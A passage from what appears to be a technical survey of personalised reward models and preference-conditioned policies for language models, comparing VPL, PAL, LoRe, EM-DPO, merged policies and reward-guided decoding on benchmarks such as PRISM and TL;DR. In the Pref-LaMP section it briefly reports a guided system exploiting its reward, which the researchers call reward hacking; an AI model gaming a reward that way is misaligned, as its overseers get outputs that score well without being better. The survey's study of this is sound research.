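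*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a more informative check. It predicts each user's held-out choices with a reward fitted to that user, one fitted to another randomly chosen user, and one fitted to everyone. If the user's own reward predicts no better than the other user's, the personal part contains nothing specific to that user. This check would also detect a z that changes the reward for irrelevant reasons, which counting active units can miss.

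*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found VPL the strongest of several personalised reward models on three datasets, although a high ranking doesn't prove that z was responsible. Other papers' versions of VPL may also differ from the original. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for example, puts a written user profile in the prompt, so the reward model could adapt to the user without z.

### Mixture priors and discrete codes

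Standard VPL has a prior with a single peak, so its penalty pulls all users towards the same point. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior with several peaks, one for each shared preference style. A user can then stay close to the prior and still differ from other users. The paper reports better accuracy than VPL on three benchmarks, including one built with data from PRISM's real participants.

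*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts VPL to *federated learning*, in which preference data stay on users' devices. Each device, or client, has little data, all of it from one user, which makes collapse more likely. The method builds a client's prior from other clients' distributions and learns which of them to weight most. It also pulls the values of z towards two well-separated points.

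The experiment simulated clients from HH-RLHF, giving half of them only helpfulness comparisons and half only harmlessness comparisons, and then trained a policy conditioned on the hidden preference variable z. GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with those of an untrained baseline. In a test with ten clients used in training and ten new ones, ordinary federated VPL won 56% of helpfulness comparisons for the training clients and 49% for the new ones. The new method won 65% and 63%, and methods with one shared reward won about 47% for both groups.

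Koo and colleagues say that ordinary federated VPL suffers from collapse, based on plots in which the two kinds of client overlap. But it scored 56% on the training clients, well above the shared methods, so z may have carried some information that did not transfer to new users.

A larger doubt is that the published formula for their reward model adjusts the scores of options A and B by an amount that depends on z but not on the answers' content. With a fixed z for each client, this adjustment could favour whichever answer came first, but it could not make the model weight helpfulness above harmlessness. Unless the code differs from the formula, the personalised reward can't explain the improvement.

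Both methods use a continuous z. Other designs use discrete latents, which represent preferences as codes chosen from a learned list. *Discrete Preference Learning for Personalized Multimodal Generation* (2026) stacks several such lists in layers. Three layers of 96 codes worked best for text and four for images, and adding more layers reduced performance. If each layer supplies one code, three layers allow about 885,000 combinations, or nearly 20 bits, far more than needed to distinguish the user types in these reward-model tests.

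A model with many possible codes can still collapse, since training may use only one of them. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) describes this discrete form of collapse, in which every input maps to the same latent state. Codes must also depend on the user. Those in *Latent Preference Coding* (2025) can represent several considerations behind a preference, but they depend on the prompt, so two people who send the same prompt get the same representation.

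### The limits of simulated users

Poddar and colleagues built artificial users because they had no large, realistic dataset of diverse preferences, and they call this a key limitation. Kim and Kim relied on the same kind of users. These users follow one rule without mistakes, unlike the people in the repeat-choice study. Noise alone may not prevent a model from inferring preferences, since SPL still scored 61.4% on UF-P-4 when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the preferences.

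The small number of user types is a harder problem to solve. UF-P-4 has four, so two bits in z are enough to identify a user's type, and policies trained on the resulting rewards could have at most two bits of between-user variety. All users in the dataset who favor honesty also have identical preferences.

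## Reward-model tests: mixtures and multiple heads

In a latent-variable model, z can change the score in almost any way, so it is hard to find out what z has captured. Mixtures and multi-head models are simpler. They learn a short list of reward functions from everyone's choices, then describe each person by one of these functions or by a set of weights over them. The model therefore needs fewer choices from each new user, but the list limits how much two users' rewards can differ.

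### Sorting people into groups

Chakraborty and colleagues' mixture uses *hard clustering*, which puts each person in exactly one group. Developers choose the number of groups in advance, and the algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups and refitting each group's model. To find the model that best explains a person's choices, the algorithm multiplies the Bradley-Terry probabilities each model gives those choices and picks the model with the highest product.

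In their test, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, half with one set of preferences and half with another. On all three datasets, the algorithm had sorted every annotator correctly after the fourth iteration.

Their pooled model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% with equal groups to 49% when the majority was only twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority rose from 67% with equal groups to 72% at ten to one. Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, was 69% in both cases, so a developer who tracked only the average would not have noticed either change.

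The clustering test used groups of equal size, so it doesn't show that the algorithm can find a small minority. Suppose half of users pick detailed answers 70% of the time and the other half pick them 30% of the time. Separately, 98% of users pick secular answers over religious ones 90% of the time, and the other 2% do the reverse. If developers allow two groups, splitting users by detail raises the average log-probability of a choice about detail by 0.082. Splitting them by religion raises the average for choices about religion by only 0.034. With equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, splitting users by detail fits the data better, and both reward models learn the majority's preference for secular answers.

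Hard clustering can also find groups that don't exist. Suppose nobody prefers either of two styles, A and B, and each person chooses at random in five comparisons. The algorithm can split them into people who happened to pick A at least three times and everyone else. The first group picked A in 69% of its comparisons, so at β = 0.1 a policy trained on that group's reward favours A by about 2,700 to one. A pooled policy would have given everyone both styles. New choices from the same people would expose the error, because neither group's reward model would predict them better than chance.

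### Blending prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a weighted mix of several *prototypes* learned from everyone's choices, rather than assigning the user to one group. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. In one version, each prototype is a point in a learned space. The weighted average of these points is the user's ideal point, and the user prefers answers closer to it. In the other version, each prototype turns the prompt into a vector, and an answer scores higher the better its own vector lines up with the user's weighted average of those vectors. For a new user, the system estimates only the weights and keeps the shared parts fixed.

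The ideal-point version restricts per-user variety because it gives each user a single favourite location. A user might enjoy very short stories and very long ones but nothing in between. Unless the learned space places the two kinds close together, the model can only put this user's ideal point at one extreme or in the middle, where medium-length stories score highest.

Chen and colleagues tested the second version on a variant of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. In this variant, the annotators' choices are replaced with those of simulated users, a majority of whom always prefer the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten labelled comparisons from each new user, the model predicted 91.6% of new users' choices, close to its 92.8% for users in the training data. An existing personalised form of DPO reached 91.0% for training users but only 55.3%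 for new ones, about the same as ordinary DPO.

Once the system has learned the prototypes, it can evidently place a new user among them quickly. But it only had to learn whether each of these users preferred long or short summaries, and ten comparisons are plenty for that.

### Weighted heads

Other designs write a user's reward as a weighted sum of K shared heads:

r_u(x, y) = a_u1 × φ_1(x, y) + … + a_uK × φ_K(x, y)

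Each head φ_k scores the answer differently, and a_uk is that head's weight for user u. The second version of PAL is a special case of this model. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict which films someone will like from a few of that person's ratings and from other people's.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) start with an existing reward model that represents each answer as 4,096 numbers. They leave that model unchanged and learn K heads, each a weighted sum of those numbers. Each user's weights on the heads are non-negative and sum to one, as in PAL. They choose K between 2 and 50 by testing on held-out data.

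In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) let the weights be positive or negative. They arrange the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and use a standard matrix decomposition to find the main patterns of disagreement. They then train the heads and weights further to predict users' choices better, with a penalty on large weights. Without the decomposition as a starting point, results varied much more between training runs.

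This approach needs many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM doesn't provide. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore added choices by language models playing PRISM participants, 50 for each prompt. Community Alignment has some of the overlap they needed.

To estimate a new user's weights, their system asks the user about the pair on which its current estimate is least certain, updates the estimate and repeats. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

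The table compares accuracy for users who were not in the training data. PAL's pooled baseline is ordinary DPO, and LoRe's is a single head on the same 4,096 numbers.

| Method and data | Source of the choices | Prototypes or heads | Labels per new user | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, TL;DR by length | Fixed rule | 2 | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| LoRe, PersonalLLM, very diverse users | Simulated users | 2–50 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
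| LoRe, PersonalLLM, similar users | Simulated users | 2–50 | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| LoRe, TL;DR, 100 labels per training user | Human annotators | 2–50 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| LoRe, TL;DR, 150 labels per training user | Human annotators | 2–50 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe, PRISM | Human participants | 2–50 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM's simulated users score answers with a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. LoRe assumes that preferences take this form, so the test favours it. The test shows that LoRe can recover such users from nine labels, but it doesn't show that real people resemble them.

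Shenfeld and colleagues built their own simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise responses. With five answers from a new user, VPL did as well as their weighted heads (78% against 77%), but it fell behind with ten (80% against 83%) and twenty (80% against 85%). PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61% at the same three points. These figures appear to be AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a model separates the two possible choices, on which guessing scores 50%. They are therefore not comparable with the accuracies in the table.

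More heads can describe more tastes, but they also require more answers from each user. With 40 answers per user on the extended PRISM data, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six heads. People may still differ in more than six ways, since language models supplied the added choices and a taste that few people hold has little effect on average performance.

Lee and colleagues criticise existing methods of this kind for estimating each user's weights in isolation and treating the estimate as certain. Replacing the estimate with a range of possible weights would not by itself make the policy more cautious. Averaging the reward over the range gives the same score as using the average weights, because the reward is linear in the weights. The uncertainty affects the answers only if the system uses it explicitly, for example by shrinking rewards when the range is wide.

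### Heads for people and heads for qualities

With hard clustering, each head represents a group of people. It is a complete reward, so it includes the preferences that the group shares with everyone else. In other designs, each head represents a quality of the answer, such as helpfulness, and a user's weight on that head is how much the quality matters to them.

A learned head can represent a single taste or a mixture of several, and the data don't always determine which. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main directions their method had found, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits they had given the simulated users. But they point out that developers could mix the heads together and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any score. Users' choices can therefore show which tastes the heads express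 together without determining what any one head means.

In the MPO experiment with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, max-min aggregation protected the lowest-scoring quality rather than the worst-off users. Protecting qualities can still help users if each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one. Each user's expected reward is then a weighted average of the heads' expected rewards and can't be below the lowest of them, so raising the lowest one raises the lower bound for every user. If weights can be negative, this bound doesn't hold. For example, a policy that scores well on formality is bad for a user who dislikes formality.

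### How the heads limit variety

With hard clustering, K groups lead to at most K conditional policies. Weighted heads have no such limit, because users can combine them in different proportions. Suppose one head scores answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.6, and another scores them at 0, 1 and 0.6. Users who put more than 60% of their weight on the first head like A best, and those who put more than 60% on the second like B best. Everyone in between likes C best. Two heads thus produce three favourites, and could produce many more if there were more answers.

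The weights also change how narrow each user's policy is. If the reference model writes all three answers equally often and β is 0.1, a user with 90% of their weight on the first head gets A 95% of the time and has 0.28 bits of per-user variety. A user with equal weights gets A, B and C 21%, 21% and 58% of the time and has 1.41 bits. Equal weights may mean that this user likes both styles, or that the system knows little about the user. Chen and colleagues suggest giving new users the average of existing users' weights until they have made some choices. New users would then tend to get the compromise answer.

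A more serious limit is the *span* of the heads, meaning all the rewards that some set of weights can produce. Of the two users struggling with a loss, one wants an answer that draws on their faith. If the heads measure only length and formality, and the two users agree about both, they get the same weights, scores and answers, however many comparisons they make. The model treats a taste outside the span as if everyone felt the same way about it. If a head happens to favour secular answers slightly, so that their reward is 0.2 higher for both users, both get a secular answer 88% of the time at β = 0.1.

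The system can also attribute a user's choices to the wrong preference. If the religious answers in the first user's comparisons were usually longer, the best fit raises that user's weight on length, and the policy then gives them longer secular answers. This increases variety between users without giving this user the religious answers they wanted.

Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one restricts the model further. It can represent a user who prefers B to A only if at least one head scores B above A, because a weighted average of the heads' scores can't favour B if none of them do. These weights also pass on in full any reward that all the heads share, such as a slight preference for familiar plots.

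### When users' choices reveal the heads

A system has to learn the heads before it can estimate weights for new users. If nobody in the training data cares about humour, their choices carry no information about which answers are funny. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* studies when the available users are diverse enough for this. Its condition is that their weight vectors together cover every direction in which an error in the heads could change the best answer for someone. One way to meet it is for the weight vectors to span all the heads, which for ten heads takes at least ten users with linearly independent weight vectors.

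The paper measures *regret*, which is the reward a user loses by getting the answer that the learned model ranks first instead of their true favourite. Under the diversity condition, the total regret of a simple learner that acts on its current estimate stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. With logged comparisons, the amount of data needed to bring expected regret down to ε grows only with log(1/ε). The paper proves that without the condition, total regret for a broad class of learners grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

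These results concern how efficiently a system finds each user's favourite answer, not how varied its outputs are. Two users with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) span two heads even if they have the same favourite answer to every prompt. Regret depends only on the top-ranked answer, so a policy that always gave each user the same answer could have zero regret. The proofs assume that every user prefers one answer to all others by a fixed margin, which excludes a user who likes ten stories equally.

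The claim that diversity is necessary looks weaker than the claim that it is sufficient. The theorem for logged comparisons assumes the fixed margin and some technical conditions, but not user diversity. Those assumptions may be enough on their own when the set of users is fixed, as it is throughout the paper. If two reward models predict the same choices for all of these users, they also rank the same answers first, so confusing the two does no harm. An inaccurate humour head does harm only when a new user cares about humour, and the theorems don't cover new users.

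In the paper's online simulation, which had ten users and ten heads, total regret levelled off within the first 200,000 of 400,000 rounds. The simulation met the diversity condition, so it can't show what happens when the condition fails.

### How much of the gain survives with real users

LoRe's results on human choices are mixed. On TL;DR, its lead over the pooled model for new annotators was 6.2 points when each training annotator supplied 100 comparisons, but only 2.4 points when each supplied 150. LoRe barely changed, while the pooled model improved by more than four points. Part of the larger lead may have come from coping better with scarce data rather than from capturing differences in taste. The dataset also had only 40 annotators in total.

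On PRISM, Bose and colleagues report a ten-point lead for LoRe on new users with fewer than four labels each. If everyone had the same weights, LoRe's heads would reduce to one weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, the same kind of model as the pooled baseline. The advantage must therefore come from the personal weights or from differences in training. Accuracy rose as users supplied more labels, which suggests that the weights matter. Scoring each person's choices with someone else's weights would test this more directly. In the same comparison, VPL and PAL scored 58.2% and 59.0% for new users, below the pooled model's 61.0%.

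Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in an independent comparison in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, also found that VPL and PAL did worse than a pooled model on real users. Their data came from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions that a language model classified as open to personal taste, and pairs of answers on which automated judges disagreed. This selection should favour personalised models.

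Their own method, SynthesizeMe, prompts a language model to guess why a user made each choice and keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices. It then uses these guesses to write a short description of the user, called a *persona*. The table shows accuracy with two sizes of Llama model.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
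| Pooled | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Pooled, with personas added | 69.0% | 67.3% | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |

The comparison was uneven because the pooled model trained on the full, unfiltered datasets, which had tens of thousands of entries, while the filtered Chatbot Arena data had only 23 training users. The results still show that a developer with plenty of ordinary comparisons may predict individual choices better by ignoring who made them, but they don't prove that personal tastes are unimportant. The benchmark did not include LoRe, so it neither confirms nor contradicts LoRe's result on PRISM.

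Personas helped more when a language model judged the answers without fine-tuning, raising accuracy by up to 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena. On PRISM, with the largest Llama model, a judge given personas and example choices reached 57.0% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for one given the user's demographic details. This agrees with the evidence from human preference data that past choices predict individual tastes better than group membership does.

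Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their heads, which they had learned entirely from simulated users, on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices to set the weights, then compared 15 pairs of answers, each with an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to that volunteer. The adapted answer won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). With language models playing PRISM participants, the method had won 80% of comparisons after only ten choices, though against a different baseline model. The volunteers' result is encouraging, but they never saw answers adapted to somebody else, so some of the changes may have been improvements that everyone would like.

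Ryan and colleagues did check their personas this way, by asking GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched what a PRISM participant had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. For personas written by the largest Llama model, GPT-4o-mini found a match 56% of the time when the persona and the statement came from the same person, and 46% to 47% of the time when they came from different people.

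## Policy training: do different users receive different answers?

To personalise answers, a reward has to change the text a user receives as well as predict the user's choices. To test whether conditional rewards preserve variety, researchers would have to give the same prompts to several users' policies, sample each policy many times, and compare the answers with a pooled policy's. The five studies discussed here mainly report win rates, ranking accuracy or similarity to a user's own writing. None reports per-user, between-user or population variety in its main results. The reported results and each system's design still give some indication of how much its users' answers could have varied.

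### One policy for opposed tastes

In the GPT-2 experiment on film reviews, the pooled policy had done poorly on the minority's preference for brevity. Chakraborty and colleagues found that max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. But the two groups' preferences did not conflict, because the majority cared almost only about sentiment and the minority only about length. A short, positive review satisfies both groups, so a policy that wrote the same review every time could have done just as well.

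In their larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used tastes that do conflict. GPT-4 acted as the raters, and the researchers trained Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's answers to 50 open-ended prompts with the original model's answers. The table shows how often the trained policy won, judged first by taste A and then by taste B.

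| Taste A / taste B | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten times as many A users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for a schoolchild / only for a PhD student | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / fully informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

When the majority was ten times larger than the minority, the pooled policies did worse than the original model by the minority's taste, while the max-min policies did better than the original by both groups' tastes. However, the max-min policies appear to have used reward models learned from equal numbers of A and B users, so it is fairer to compare them with the pooled policies trained on equal groups. Against those, max-min raised the lower of the two win rates by 1 to 6 points, which could easily be chance with only 50 prompts.

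The win rates also hint at what the max-min policies wrote. If two tastes were exact opposites, any answer that beat the original model's by one taste would lose by the other, so the two win rates would add up to 100%, ignoring ties. The sums are 100% to 101% for the pooled policies with a large majority, but 111% to 118% for the max-min policies. Writing half the answers in style A and half in style B could not produce the higher sums, because each answer would still win by one taste and lose by the other. Some answers must have beaten the original model's by both tastes, perhaps because they were clearer or because GPT-4 also rewarded general quality. As with GPT-2, max-min training may have succeeded by producing answers that suit everyone rather than by keeping several styles.

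The appendices contain no measure of diversity either. One describes a delivery vehicle on a grid, where max-min training finds a single route intended to serve two groups. A max-min policy gives all users the same distribution of answers, so by design there is no between-user variety. The same is true of *Latent Preference Coding*, because its codes depend on the prompt and not on the user.

### A policy for each inferred group

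Other researchers train several policies and skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proposes EM-DPO, which starts with one copy of the reference model for each group of annotators. It estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, based on how well each copy explains that person's choices. It then trains every copy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps.

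Suppose two groups are equally common, and a person has made three choices. If the first group's copy gives each choice a probability of 70% and the second group's copy gives each 30%, the person counts 93% towards the first group and 7% towards the second. Hard clustering would assign this person entirely to the first group.

Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that if each user compares only one pair of answers, even infinitely many users may not be enough to recover the groups. Suppose half of users give answers A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. In every pair, each answer wins half the time, just as it would if nobody had a preference. But when these users choose among all three answers, they pick B only 12% of the time, compared with 33% for people who choose at random. Under some technical conditions, one choice among three answers per user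 is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes. Many varied two-way comparisons from each user would also work, but the number needed grows with the complexity of the reward model.

The test used simulated users who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made a single choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked the chosen phrase above a rejected one.

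| Training | Personality 1 (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The preferences of the two opposite personalities cancel out in the pooled data, so the pooled policy mostly learns those of the third. Having people choose among three options helps EM-DPO serve the other two, but it remains far behind training that is given each user's personality. The test is deliberately hard because each person makes only one choice.

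A second test used survey questions from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Simulated users answered in the same proportions as people in their country. For instance, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. The simulated answers therefore preserved the disagreement within each country, unlike the training data in Ramesh and colleagues' study, which kept only the most popular answer.

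Averaged over the four countries, EM-DPO ranked 73.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.0% for a single pooled policy and 74.0% for separate policies trained with the countries known. Personalising hardly improved accuracy, but it raised the average *reward margin* from 1.03 for the pooled policy to 1.38 for EM-DPO. This margin is β times the amount by which training raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. If β were 0.1, the difference in margin would multiply the odds by about 30.

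Chidambaram and colleagues also note that EM-DPO's margins exceeded those of the policies trained with known countries, and suggest that the method found further structure within countries. Sharper policies would also explain this result, because a policy can increase its margins by moving more probability towards answers it already ranked first, without ranking any more pairs correctly. The theory predicts such sharpening when averaging no longer shrinks the reward gaps. But margins compare only two answers at a time, so they don't show how much entropy each policy lost.

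For the Mexican question, the simulated choices imply a reward gap of about 1.9 between support and opposition. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 1, the optimal policy for Mexico would favour support by about 6.5 to 1, as in the survey. With β at 0.1, it would favour support by more than 100 million to 1. Perfectly fitted policies for each country could therefore express different opinions in different countries while removing nearly all disagreement within each one.

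The evaluation also assumes that each group gets the right policy. For each country, Chidambaram and colleagues score whichever policy has the largest margin on that country's test data. This shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that the system would choose it for a new user.

When the user's group is unknown, they combine the group policies into one by minimising the largest *regret*, the reward a group loses compared with its own policy. On the survey data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for the pooled policy and 3.54 for an equal average of the group policies. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. The equal average can still produce every group's favourite answers, as a random mixture did in the three-answer example, but it had the highest regret in both tests. Low regret doesn't imply variety, because this version of regret leaves out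 the KL penalty, and a policy narrower than a group's own can therefore have no regret.

### Merging policies to suit a user

The compute needed to train a separate policy for every combination of tastes grows quickly with the number of tastes. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one policy for each taste and merges them when a user asks for several. It uses three pairs of tastes, which Chakraborty and colleagues later adopted. A user picks one taste from each pair, for example answers that are easy, concise and friendly, so there are eight possible combinations but only six policies to train. The merged model's weights are a weighted average of the chosen policies' weights.

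The approach extends *rewarded soups*, an earlier method by Ramé and colleagues that merges policies trained with different automatic reward models. Jang and colleagues say that the earlier work mostly used reward models trained on the same data, while their own uses feedback on preferences that may conflict.

If training changes the weights only slightly, the log-probabilities of answers change roughly in proportion. Averaging the weights then approximates a weighted product of the policies, like the one in MPO, rather than a random mixture. Merging a friendly policy with an unfriendly one would therefore tend to produce a neutral tone, not a mixture of friendly and unfriendly answers. Averaging three policies also reduces each taste's influence to about a third, which could leave users with more variety than a policy trained fully on one taste would. Jang and colleagues did not test either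 prediction.

They compared merged policies with several alternatives on 50 prompts, for all eight combinations of tastes. Both GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers judged the answers. The table shows how often each system beat ordinary RLHF with a pooled reward, excluding ties.

| System compared with pooled RLHF | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not adapted to the user | 44.5% | 46.6% |
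| Original model, with the tastes in the prompt | 62.2% | 47.3% |
| One policy trained on all eight combinations | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| Merged policies | 54.9% | 55.0% |

The single conditional policy and the merged policies both beat pooled RLHF, whether GPT-4 or people judged the answers. But the merged policies' lead doesn't prove that they gave different users suitably different answers. Pooled RLHF had about as large a lead over the original model, winning 55.5% of the time with GPT-4 as judge and 53.4% with people, and neither of those systems adapted to the user. Because the eight combinations balance every taste against its opposite, RLHF's lead must come mainly from improvements that appeal to users with different tastes. Judging each answer by the opposite user's tastes would have tested whether the merged policies adapted their answers to the user.

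The prompting results are another reason for caution. GPT-4 preferred the prompted model's answers to those from RLHF by a wide margin, while people slightly preferred RLHF. GPT-4 may give too much credit to answers that display a requested style, and Chakraborty and colleagues used it as their only judge for the same tastes.

Merging was more practical when Jang and colleagues added two new styles, "sassy" and "sarcastic", which raised the number of combinations to 16. They had to retrain the single conditional policy on all 16, but merging required only two new policies. The merged policies won 59.1% of the comparisons between the two methods.

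With equal weights and equally common combinations, eight conditional policies can provide at most 3 bits of between-user variety, and 16 can provide at most 4. The system could come close to these limits, since an explanation written for a child seldom shares wording with one written for a specialist. Jang and colleagues already had answers to the same 50 prompts for eight simulated users, so they could have used embedding distances between those answers as a first measure of between-user variety. To measure per-user variety, they would also have needed repeated samples for each combination.

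### Steering a shared policy with a personal reward

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, argue that training a policy for every user takes too much computation. They study *reward-guided decoding*, which uses a personal reward to steer one shared policy word by word. At each step, the system takes the most probable next tokens and gives each a score:

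score = log-probability under the shared model + λ × personal reward

It then outputs the token with the highest score. Because it never samples, a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer, so per-user variety is zero. Between-user variety depends entirely on how often different rewards lead to different tokens.

Rezk and colleagues first asked whether accurate reward models also give good guidance. They define *policy accuracy* as the share of comparisons in which the decoding score ranks the user's preferred answer above the rejected one. It tests the score on existing answers, not on text the system generates.

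On TL;DR, the dataset of summaries, Kendall's τ between reward accuracy and policy accuracy across methods was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. LoRe's policy accuracy was about 81%, close to its reward accuracy of 83%. A simpler method that gives each user a small network had a reward accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50% to 55%. VPL had a reward accuracy of 69% and a policy accuracy of about 60%. The shared model reached 62% to 65% without any reward, so LoRe was the only personalised method that improved on it.

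Part of this gap could be an artefact because, as printed, the formula for the shared model divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, but the formula for guided decoding doesn't. Each additional token usually lowers the total, so longer answers tend to get lower guided scores. Comparisons among guided methods are less affected because they all use the same kind of total, but they include only eight methods, so the exact value of τ is uncertain.

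Results on PRISM were similar, with τ between 0.17 and 0.29. LoRe had a ten-point lead on this dataset in its original test, but in Rezk and colleagues' test it predicted 56.5% of new users' choices, while the pooled reward model predicted 64.5%, more than any personalised method. Rezk and colleagues attribute the difference to published results that couldn't be reproduced from the released code, missing pooled baselines and inconsistent datasets. They also used much smaller reward models than the one LoRe was originally built on, so the two tests don't settle whether LoRe helps real users.

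Rezk and colleagues say that VPL had the highest policy accuracy on PRISM despite its less accurate reward, which reverses the methods' ranking by reward accuracy. This holds for the two smaller language models, but the pooled reward did slightly better with the two larger ones. All the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

### What the guided models wrote

To test generated text directly, Rezk and colleagues built *Pref-LaMP*, a benchmark of titles that researchers wrote for their own papers. A system receives the abstract and must write the title. *ROUGE-1* measures how many words the generated title shares with the researcher's. The table shows reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 for four systems guided by a reward and three that use none. The guided systems all used reward models of the same small size, while the shared language model ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion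 parameters.

| System | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5B | ROUGE-1, 3B | ROUGE-1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model alone | none | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0% | 35.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 31.0 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | none | 38.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
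| Relevant examples from the user in the prompt | none | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The pooled reward and LoRe differ by almost 20 points in reward accuracy but have nearly identical ROUGE-1 scores (45.96 and 45.97 with the 7-billion-parameter model). This suggests that the two systems often wrote the same titles, although equal averages don't prove it. If they did, LoRe's personal rewards seldom changed the text and added little, if any, variety between users.

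A reward can also look more useful than it is if researchers use it to evaluate the outputs it guided. The pooled reward scored guided titles above unguided ones in 99.9% of cases, but guidance raised ROUGE-1 by about half a point or less with the larger models. Rezk and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the system finds text that scores well without being better. Across methods, reward accuracy, policy accuracy and the win rate measured by the reward itself did not predict ROUGE-1, and their correlations with it were all slightly negative.

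Putting examples of the user's past choices in the prompt worked better than any personal reward when the shared model had at least 3 billion parameters. The standard test used eight examples, and selecting ones relevant to the current abstract helped further. Smaller models did better with a reward, perhaps because they make poor use of examples.

One weakness of Pref-LaMP as a test of personal taste is that the rejected title in each comparison belongs to another paper on a similar subject. A reward model can often reject it because it doesn't match the abstract, without using any information about the researcher's style. This helps explain why the pooled reward reached 85% accuracy. The gap between the pooled reward and LoRe may mostly reflect how well each matches titles to abstracts, so the gap is weak evidence that modelling personal taste accurately fails to improve text.

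The benchmark also can't measure variety. Each abstract has one real title by one researcher, so it doesn't compare what two users would receive for the same abstract. A system that produced several excellent titles in different words would not score higher than one that always produced the same title.

These results also do not show that full training would fail. Reward models learn from complete answers, but guided decoding needs a score for every token, including those in unfinished sentences. Rezk and colleagues recognise this as a known source of error, but they note that GenARM, which is designed to give token-level rewards, had similar problems, and they suggest that the cause may lie in decoding itself. Full training can score finished answers and adjust the policy over many examples. This would avoid the errors from scoring partial answers, but it would also give the policy more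 opportunity to exploit mistakes in the reward.

Full training doesn't require a separate policy for every user, which would take a lot of compute. One policy can serve everyone if it takes the latent preference variable z as an input, as VPL's policy did in the robot tests. Rezk and colleagues did not test a language policy of this kind.

### Learning from a user's own writing

A personal policy can also learn without a reward. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores about 32,000 trainable numbers for each user and reshapes them into a *prefix*, a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. A second prefix draws on the user's past records, emphasizing those that are recent and relevant to the request. A small set of extra weights, shared by all users, helps the language model respond to both prefixes. Training maximizes the probability of the user's own past outputs.

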